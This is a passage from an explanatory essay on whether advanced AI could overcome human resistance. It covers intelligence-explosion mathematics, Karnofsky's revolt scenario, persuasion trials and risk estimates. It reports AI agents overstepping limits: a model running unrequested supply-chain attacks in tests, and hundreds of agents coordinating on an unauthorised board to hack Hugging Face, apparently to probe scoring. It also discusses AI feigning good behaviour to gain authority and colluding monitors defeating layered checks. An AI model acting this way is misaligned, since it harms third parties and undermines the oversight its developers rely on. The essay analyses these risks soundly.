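Yudkowsky's scenario began with protein folding, a problem that has since become much easier. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many shapes from the chain alone, often about as accurately as an experiment, and the company later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Amodei points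 out that decades of careful physical modelling hadn't achieved this.

In this case computation replaced a great deal of laboratory work. A biologist who once had to grow crystals of a protein to find its shape can now often look it up. Anyone who argued in 2010 that growing crystals was an unavoidable bottleneck would have been wrong.

AlphaFold could do this because it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent about fifty years measuring. Its developers could also test its predictions against new measurements. No such archive exists for diamondoid machines, because nobody has ever made one, so an AI designing them would have to rely much more on theory and on its own experiments. Even for proteins, a drug company that knows the shape still needs trials to find out whether a drug that fits it is safe, so AlphaFold has shortened one step in developing a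 drug and left the later ones about as long as they were.

### A trial with beginners

Some laboratory work requires manual skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how far AI can supply that skill. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, without teaching them how to do the work. Together, the tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy.

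Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. AI did seem to help with growing cells, which 69% of the AI group managed, compared with 55% of the other group. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

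The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished the central tasks that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is evidence against a huge benefit from AI, but AI could easily have provided a smaller, useful one.

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. That makes sense for steps such as keeping cells free of contamination, which are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. For DNA assembly, however, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. These were errors in thinking, which a better model could correct without doing any lab work. Both the beginners' lack of practical skill and the AI's mistakes therefore affected the results, and we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed.

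The models are also more than a year old, and the participants weren't skilled at using them. Two in five never showed a model a picture of their work. Amodei's forecast is about an AI that directs trained biologists and laboratory robots, so an experiment on beginners is weak evidence about it.

### AI that improves AI

AI research is mostly thinking and computing, so one might expect few bottlenecks. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. He reasoned that it could build a better successor, which could do the same, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

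Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how such a process would behave. Researchers often describe it with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k A^{r}$$

where A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast that ability grows, and k is a constant. If r is 1, ability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is less than 1, it grows more slowly than that. If r is above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date.

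One version takes its r from the economics of research and measures A by how much AI labour a computer can supply:

$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Here λ describes how much extra researchers help, given that they get in each other's way, and β describes how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and growth explodes. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential, even though AI is doing all the research. So AI can improve AI without setting off an explosion. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, call it a strong assumption that explosive growth would continue for long. They expect various obstacles to slow it well before it approached infinity, giving an S-shaped curve, but say that nobody knows where the slowing would start.

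Ord makes a different objection. The equation lets an improvement take effect at once, whereas a real AI has to design its successor, train it and test it before the successor can start work. He calls the time for one such round the generation time. Ability can reach infinity by a definite date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date, which requires

$$T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots < \infty$$

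where T<sub>n</sub> is the length of the nth round. The rounds must therefore shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. If each is half as long as the one before, the sum is finite. If the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and so on, it isn't. How much each round achieves can't make up for this. Even if every round multiplied the AI's ability by a trillion, ability would stay finite as long as no round took less than a day.

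Ord illustrates the finite case with an old idea of Solomonoff's. If AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years, they can then run twice as fast and achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. If, more realistically, no round can take less than three months, the AIs double their speed four times in the first three years and nine months. After that they double it every three months, so their speed grows 16-fold each year and about a million-fold over the next five years. The three-month minimum prevents infinite speed but still allows growth that few people would find reassuring.

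Growth can also speed up without becoming infinite. If the rounds have a fixed length but each achieves a larger percentage gain than the last, growth is faster than exponential for as long as that continues. Ord says he isn't sure anyone in the field believes ability would become infinite, so his result mainly corrects the mathematics. The practical question is how short a round can get and how far ability rises before something stops it.

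The length of a round depends on what the AI is improving. In Ord's examples, a round takes decades for a new way of printing computer chips, months for a better way of training models, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. Those software changes are unlikely to go far alone, because the model itself stays the same. Amdahl's law also applies within each round. If training and testing take one month of a six-month round, instant research makes the round at most six times as fast. To go further, the AI would have to shorten the training.

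Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI took over the research, settle at a fast but steady rate once the rounds couldn't get shorter, and then level off. It might level off well below the best possible intelligence, for instance because nobody had the data to train certain skills. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report how long their rounds take, which would give outsiders some warning if the rounds began to get shorter.

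### Delay or prevention

Even if none of the slow steps in a project get faster, an AI that thinks instantly might finish in two years what would take people ten. The slow steps would limit the AI to five times human speed, but it would still have an eight-year lead over people working without AI. Whether that lead is decisive depends on the project and on how quickly others can respond, since their response will have slow steps too. For example, a country needs time to produce and distribute a vaccine, even if the vaccine is designed quickly.

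Jones warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. A system works only if every essential part works, so ruining one part is enough to break it. In 1986 a single failed seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although nearly everything else on it worked. An AI that was superhuman only at programming would add little to GDP on Jones and Tonetti's figures, yet someone could use it to attack the financial system.

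An AI could do damage without gaining control, though. If it wrecked the power grid, it would shut down the computers it runs on. Before it could do without people, it would need its own supply of electricity, chips and repairs, and the bottlenecks would slow the construction this requires. They therefore protect people much better against an AI trying to replace human industry than against one that is only trying to disrupt it, or that someone is using to disrupt it.

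Building also takes place where people can see it. In titotal's account of laboratory work, somebody has to order and deliver the parts, prepare the samples and maintain the equipment, and a mistake at any stage can delay the work by weeks. He thinks that if people looked, they would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an AI that tried to develop nanofactories. A reader replied that a calculation that takes months would not stop an AI that could wait undetected, but added that if the plan took years, the AI would risk rival AI systems making their own attempts.

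A laboratory run entirely by robots would remove most of the human steps on titotal's list, and fully robotic factories would remove more. He calls such a laboratory a massive undertaking, and an AI couldn't build it with nanofactories, which it wouldn't have yet. But people may build automated laboratories and factories anyway, to make medicines and goods more cheaply, and this would remove those steps whether or not any AI intended it.

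It would be hard to tell from economic growth alone whether a remaining bottleneck was permanent. The slower of Jones and Tonetti's projections compares an economy that eventually automates everything with one in which 3% of tasks always need a person. Growth looks the same in both for the next 75 years, but in the long run it explodes in the first and sinks to a low rate in the second. Decades of modest growth would therefore be poor evidence that people will always be needed somewhere. It would be more informative to check which essential steps still need people and how quickly machines are learning to do them.

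## How a thinking system gets effects in the world

As long as people do most of the essential work in the economy, an AI can build or move very little by itself. To affect the world outside its computer, it has to either get people to act for it or take control of machines they own. It could persuade people, break into computers, earn and spend money, or receive authority from people who find it useful. Whether it could overcome human resistance depends on how much its abilities help with each of these methods and how well people can block them.

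### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat humanity without the far superior intellect that many accounts give it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he considers AIs that can do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer, and argues that they could win through their numbers. He assumes for the sake of argument that they all want to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for later posts.

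His estimate relies on the idea that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Once a company has trained a model, it can use the same hardware to run copies:

$$\text{copy-years} = \frac{C}{c \times Y}$$

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, c is the number per second that one copy needs, and Y is the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup>. Karnofsky, using a report by Ajeya Cotra, sets C at 10<sup>30</sup> and c at 10<sup>14</sup>, which gives about 320 million copy-years. If the training took a year, the company could then run 320 million copies at once.

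This is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Running day and night, the copies would work as many hours as 1.4 billion people in full-time jobs.

Karnofsky simplifies a lot, assuming that human-level AI arrives around 2036 as a single system and costs a tenth of the report's central estimate to run. At the central estimate for that cost, there would be 32 million copies, though he says that using all of the report's central estimates would strengthen his point. He expects the number of copies to grow after that, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

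Karnofsky thinks switching off the servers would make things harder for the AIs but wouldn't stop them. Companies would use AIs throughout the economy because it was profitable, and the AIs would mostly behave well while they waited, as revolutionaries avoid early attacks that are sure to fail. In the meantime, the AIs could recruit human allies to buy property where nobody would switch them off. Keeping AI rare might not help, because a single escaped AI could copy itself onto all the computers that nobody was using for AI.

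The estimate shows that AI labour could become enormous without any leap in quality. But it counts the copies that a company could run on its own hardware, so the copies would start out with no resources of their own. Critics also object that many governments and firms will have AI and will keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people, but this is true only if the AIs side with each other, including those from rival companies.

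### Power rather than intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that people can keep capable AI from becoming powerful. They say we should look at power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence, which is hard to define and impossible to measure on one scale. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another of these tools.

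Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared catastrophe in two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing without limit. They say that people who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step and instead try to make sure that an all-powerful AI would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining that much power.

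They think this is feasible because they don't consider AI more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. Machines beat people at chess largely because people think slowly, and few real tasks depend so much on speed. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow system and keep people in charge of the rest. In many other tasks, much of the error comes from chance, and trained people already do about as well as possible.

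They predict from this that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that their view and the opposite one can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold it. Specific predictions like these are useful because both sides can check them.

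### Persuading people

The best test of AI persuasion so far came after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

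The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best of them could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
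| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. In the same calculation, the AI systems led the coached debaters by 4.1 points and the uncoached debaters by 6.0. Coaching may have closed some of the gap, though the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual did better than the AI, and the best, a coached debater, was 4 points behind.

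Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slowed AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all groups, those who made more claims persuaded more. Whether the claims were true mattered little, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

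This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because a debater and an AI that wrote equally fast did equally well. But they had said speed rarely matters outside tasks like chess, and it mattered a great deal in an ordinary written conversation. An AI also has the advantage that many copies of it can run at once. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 10,000 copies of a model could hold that many in 15 minutes.

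The experiments don't refute the prediction about self-interest, since people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy. The fourth experiment came a little closer. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by just under 7. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity voluntarily. They are right that giving away a pound is very different from handing over a company's passwords. Still, a threefold difference makes it hard to believe that professional persuaders are near the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

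The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the same people again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. To get lasting support, an AI would probably have to keep talking to people, and rivals could use AI to talk to them too.

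To gain control of something important, an AI might need to persuade only a few people, such as the engineers who decide whether to switch it off. They would probably be harder to persuade than the public. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Engineers would also know they were dealing with an AI, could take longer than 14 minutes, and could consult colleagues. The experiments involved strangers who had agreed to a paid conversation, so they are weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone whose job was to distrust it.

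### Forecasting elections

A good forecast doesn't change anything by itself, but it helps in choosing whom to persuade and what to buy. The persuasion results can't settle the other prediction, because an AI can't win at forecasting by writing faster. Tournaments often score forecasts with

$$\text{score} = (p - o)^2$$

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

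Suppose that events of some kind have a 70% chance of happening, and that an AI forecasts 70% while a team of trained people forecasts 65%. On average, the AI's score will be better by 0.05<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0025. On a single question, though, luck moves the difference between the two scores by about 0.046, so the AI's lead would stand out clearly only after roughly 1,300 unrelated questions. A country holds far too few elections for that. A fifty-question tournament could easily end in a tie even if the AI were consistently better, and an AI that won narrowly might just have been lucky.

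Narayanan and Kapoor also say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as slightly inaccurate probabilities. If an error of five points counts as minor, the AI in this example confirms their prediction. The AI would gain very little from its advantage in one election, but it could profit from it across thousands of bets.

### Gaining access to computers

An AI can break into a computer without anyone's agreement, and skill directly improves its chances. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's protections against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a supplier they trust. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the model's assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, as The Next Web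 reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

A run counts toward these rates only if the model both exceeds its instructions and succeeds, so the rates combine motive and ability. In the other runs, Astra may have tried and failed, or never tried. The results come from a simulation without the usual protections, so they aren't estimates of how often the released model would attack anyone.

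In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

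The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on the 16th. OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents had probably been responsible until the 20th, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

This makes Karnofsky's assumption about coordination more plausible, since hundreds of agents worked together against their developer's wishes. But about 500 of the 1,200 didn't join, even though one company was running them all. The agents' apparent aim was also very limited. An AI that breaks into a company may get its data and use its computers, but only until someone notices and shuts it out.

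Defenders can use AI too. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that this often favours them, because they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker finds them. It recommends giving every program access only to what it needs. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan qualified this in *AI as Normal Technology*, noting that businesses adopt AI slowly because they have to reorganise their work around it, while attackers don't face that delay. The danger from misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. In another post that month, they and three colleagues accepted that evidence was mounting that teams of agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

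Both posts came before the attack on Hugging Face. Their point about attackers would also apply to a misaligned AI, which could use a new hacking skill the day it acquired the skill. A hospital might need months to replace its old software, even if another AI had found every flaw in it.

### Earning and spending money

Karnofsky thinks that human-level AIs could do the work of highly paid scientists, engineers and traders, and might build an economy at least as big as the human one. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence, Grace (2022) points out that such AIs would probably have owners. A company that hires out an AI keeps the fee, and the AI will probably get no wages because it doesn't need them as motivation. Its discoveries go to customers, who become better equipped, while the AI gains nothing it can spend.

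An AI that had escaped from its owner could spend its earnings on computers to run itself and more copies, but competition would limit how fast it could grow this way. If it earned $50 an hour and cost $2 an hour to run, each hour of work would pay for 24 more copies to run for an hour. But other people's AIs could do the same work at the same cost, and competition between their owners would bring the price down. At $2.10 an hour, the escaped AI would have to work for 20 hours to run one extra copy for an hour. To grow quickly, it would have to steal or have a skill that others couldn't hire for almost nothing.

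Greater ability would therefore help an AI most if it were ahead of other AIs as well as people. One reader of Grace's post argues that an AI only slightly better than people at business could outcompete most of them almost immediately. That could happen in markets where the best product takes nearly all the sales, but the AI's owner would still receive the money.

Grace also thinks that AIs without legal rights would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics. Karnofsky answers that an AI can act through people who have those rights. A human ally could sign the lease on a building full of servers, and officials would see only a person renting property. The ally would have considerable power over the AI, since they would legally control the property and could end the arrangement by calling the police.

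### Receiving authority from people

People might give an AI authority because it does useful work, in which case it might not have to take power. Karnofsky expects this to happen by default, with AIs helping to make major decisions in companies and perhaps operating robots and military drones. The AI would then only need to be good at its job, because its users would give it authority to save money.

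Grace's main reason for doubt is that AI systems are hard to trust. Nobody understands them well enough to be sure what they want or how they will behave, so an employer choosing between a slightly better AI and a person with ordinary software may choose the person, especially when a mistake would be expensive. Intelligence doesn't solve this problem, since a very clever employee with unknown aims is more worrying than a dull one. Grace nevertheless imagines a world in which AIs own nothing and can't vote, but speak so movingly about their suffering that people are constantly tempted to hand them power.

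Narayanan and Kapoor say organisations would build trust in a system by trying it on minor tasks before letting it make important decisions. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible and it ignores the traffic laws, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They also point to self-driving cars. Waymo, known for its caution, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

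This would catch an AI that was careless or took its orders too literally, but it might miss one that behaved well on minor tasks to gain authority over important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this possibility and say that some deception has already appeared in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a system's internal workings, using other AI systems to help, and adding further defences in case the first ones fail.

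Combining several defences works well only if they fail independently. Suppose an AI has to get past five checks, each of which misses 20% of attempts. If the misses are unrelated, the AI gets past all five about once in 3,000 attempts. If copies of one model run all five checks and share a blind spot, the AI could get through as often as once in five attempts. If those copies are helping the AI, the checks are useless.

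Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that people can't approve every decision an AI makes, because reviewers would end up approving everything automatically or a less careful competitor would win. They prefer audits, continuous monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and expect businesses to want these because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their own account of social media shows where that expectation could fail. A car crash is easy to blame on the car's maker, but people still disagree about what harm social media does, so the companies had less reason to be careful. Their essay also leaves out military AI, where authority over force would matter most.

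AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both main parts of this account. It argues that organisations won't be slow to adopt advanced AI, and that controlling an AI isn't enough if its aims are wrong. *AI is not normal technology* similarly objects that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI is a normal technology. Slow adoption would still help, because it would give people time to discover which systems behaved badly while those systems had little authority.

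### People with tools

Grace questions comparing an advanced AI with people who have no AI. An AI that made pictures by itself in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in 2022 with the latest software. If people keep getting tools as capable as the AIs that act on their own, those AIs may never have an overwhelming lead.

Grace gives three reasons why an AI might still have some advantage. Developers may not be able to build an equally good tool that doesn't also pursue goals. An AI that knows the final goal can consider it at every step, while a tool has information only about its part of the job. Using one's own skill is also quicker than using a tool. She thinks this last reason matters mostly for small, rapid tasks. For example, being good at mental arithmetic may save someone money on groceries, but it gives little advantage in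 buying a house, because any buyer will take the time to use a calculator.

A reader replied that if AI is better than people, a pair of AIs must be better than a person and an AI. The reader added that the two AIs could communicate faster and the person would only be in the way, as happened in chess. But a person can benefit from an AI's thinking without contributing to it. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't let their debaters paste in text. If they had, even a complete beginner could have matched the AI's score by letting an AI write every message. People can keep up with AI this way as long as the AI they rely on really works for them. In Karnofsky's scenario it doesn't, because the AIs that people use for help are part of the revolt.

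Grace also doubts that one exceptional mind could achieve as much as a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with a genius like John von Neumann among them. An AI slightly cleverer than any person would likewise speed up a project without replacing everyone else on it.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) disputes that an AI would stay only slightly cleverer than people for long. It argues that people are visibly bad at scientific reasoning, since they can hold only a few things in mind at once and struggle to multiply modest numbers. An AI that could do science at all would have several separate ways to get far ahead, including speed, more hardware and better mathematics, so it would be odd if it stayed at the human level long enough for people to adjust. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this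 argument. Even an AI no cleverer than von Neumann would be in a different position from his if a company could run millions of copies of it, and Grace agrees that a large enough set of AIs could do what a society does.

### Damage and defeat

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. None of the evidence from 2026 comes close to that. An AI that moves opinion by 13 points could tip a close election, and one that breaks into a hospital's computers could lead to deaths, but the rest of society could still respond in both cases. To overpower humanity, an AI would have to keep what it gained while governments, companies and other AI systems tried to take it back.

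An AI would probably need several ways of affecting the world at once, because each makes up for what another lacks. Stolen computers would give it somewhere to run, money could pay for allies, and persuasion could keep them loyal. But every extra step would give people another chance to notice. If an AI needs four steps and has a 70% chance of escaping notice at each, it gets through all four only 24% of the time. Its odds improve if it can give up after a failed step and try again later.

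Grace compares AIs with corporations, which pursue profit, seek influence and can do far more than any individual. The usual argument for AI risk seems to imply that corporations should have taken over the world by now, yet laws and rival organisations mostly keep them in check. One could reply that the people who make up a corporation can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. Grace answers that this difference should then be an explicit part of the argument for AI risk. The argument would have to rely on AIs being able to do without people's cooperation, which is harder to establish than high intelligence.

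The number of AIs working for their own ends also matters, and Grace notes that the usual argument leaves it open. In one possible future she describes, most AI labour goes to the tasks people assign, and the part spent on gaining power is too small to achieve much quickly. But on Karnofsky's numbers, even if only one copy in a thousand were secretly working against its owners, there would be 320,000 of them, more than three times Grace's figure for the Manhattan Project. These copies would still have to find each other and hide their activity from the owners of the computers they ran on.

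## How beliefs about intelligence change estimates of risk

Two people can agree that an AI may one day turn against its developers and still disagree about how dangerous that would be, because only one of them expects people to stop it. How much this disagreement matters depends on what else has to go wrong before there is a catastrophe.

People in the field often sum up their view as P(doom), the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" usually means human extinction, a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for calculating its probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0%, about 50% and almost 100%, from experts such as Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yudkowsky respectively. LeCun and Hinton both helped to develop the methods behind today's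 AI, so knowing how those methods work evidently doesn't lead experts to agree on the risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A single overall estimate of risk doesn't show where two people disagree. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best people at some of the tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.

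| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
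| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate of the risk from about 5% to more than 10%. He asks readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he used his lowest and highest reasonable guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

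Multiplying probabilities can also mislead, because people are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain. An argument with more premises therefore tends to get a lower total. Ten premises at 80% each multiply to about 11%. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but the check is weak because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent. His total is also a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false.

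### Disagreeing about power alone

Beliefs about whether AI could overcome human resistance enter mostly through the fifth premise. Suppose Maria and Tom accept all of Carlsmith's other numbers from 2021. Maria thinks that misaligned AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to overpower humanity 90% of the time. Tom thinks they would manage it 5% of the time. If p is that probability, the total risk is

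$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times p \times 0.95 \approx 0.128\,p$$

Maria's total is 11.6% and Tom's is 0.64%. They agree about everything else, yet her estimate is 18 times his.

The formula also shows that confidence in human resistance can be enough to dismiss the risk, while confidence in AI's power isn't enough to make catastrophe likely. If Maria became certain that the AI would win, her total would rise only to 12.8%. To reach Hinton's 50%, she would also have to change her mind about how soon people will build such systems or how hard it is to give them the right aims. Tom can bring his total as close to zero as he likes by becoming more confident that humans would stop the AI, without changing any other premise.

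But Tom needs to be very confident. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that Tom is right and a 10% chance that Maria is right should put the total at 1.7%, and two-thirds of that comes from the chance that Maria is right.

Tom's 5% is also more extreme than it looks, because the fifth premise applies only after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith warns that people struggle to properly imagine the earlier premises having come true. Suppose someone starts out 90% sure that AI would be no match for people, and thinks a formidable AI would have an 80% chance of doing that much damage and a weak one a 10% chance. Once the damage has happened, he should be only 53% sure that AI is weak.

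Beliefs about intelligence affect the other premises too. An AI has to be very capable to do a trillion dollars of damage, so Tom might lower the fourth premise to 30% while Maria raises it to 80%. Their totals would then be 0.3% and 14%, almost fifty times apart. But intelligence could also make attacks rarer. Carlsmith notes that AI systems with a good grasp of strategy are less likely to make attempts that will probably fail, so an AI that understands its own weakness may not attack at all. The attacks that did come would be more likely to succeed than Tom assumes.

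### What surveys have measured

Real disagreements are even larger than the one between Maria and Tom. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute exercise, held in April and May 2023, that brought together 22 people with very different views of AI risk. The worried half were all specialists, while the sceptical half were mostly superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics' estimate was 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

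The journalist Dylan Matthews points out that ignorance of each other's arguments can't explain the difference between the two groups. Both encountered a lot of new information and many opposing views, which would have changed their beliefs much more if ignorance were the cause. Part of the difference may be about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years, so those sceptics can't also think AI will always be too weak to hurt us.

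We can't tell from the two totals how much of the gap came from beliefs about power. A disagreement about power as large as Maria and Tom's would account for a ratio of 18, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. But people can reach a ratio of 170 without disagreeing sharply about any one premise. If one person gives each of four premises 90% and another gives each 25%, their totals are 66% and 0.4%, about 170 times apart.

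By 2026 experts and superforecasters seemed to agree more about when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for the institute's experts and 2047 for its superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. These dates don't show whether the two groups agree about how powerful AGI would be, because people who expect it in the same year can still disagree about what it could do to people who resisted it.

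*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked more directly at the beliefs behind people's estimates. Field emailed 1,090 AI experts to ask how far they agreed with nine statements, and 111 answered. The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, while others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Of all respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs.

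None of the nine statements was about how much power greater intelligence would bring. The closest was that we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly, and 35% agreed. Someone might disagree because they think a clever AI would prevent it, that nobody would notice the bad behaviour in time, or that a company would refuse to switch off something it depended on. The answers therefore mix beliefs about intelligence with beliefs about institutions.

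Field took the statements from the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. If many of those experts had said that intelligence is overrated, one might expect a statement to cover this. A common reason for not worrying may simply be that AGI seems remote, since 42% agreed that it is too far away to worry about.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In his survey, 15% of people who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics also heard the arguments at length without changing their minds much, and a short reading about AI risk made no clear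 difference in Field's survey. About ten of his respondents were safety researchers, too few to say much about that group.

These surveys measured people's total risk estimates, their expected dates and some of their beliefs about motive and control. The claim that experts disagree about risk because they disagree about the power of intelligence is therefore an inference. It is plausible, since the arithmetic shows that such a disagreement could matter a great deal, but to test it directly, researchers would have to ask people for something like Carlsmith's fifth number and see how much of the gap between their risk estimates it explained.

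### From limits to safety

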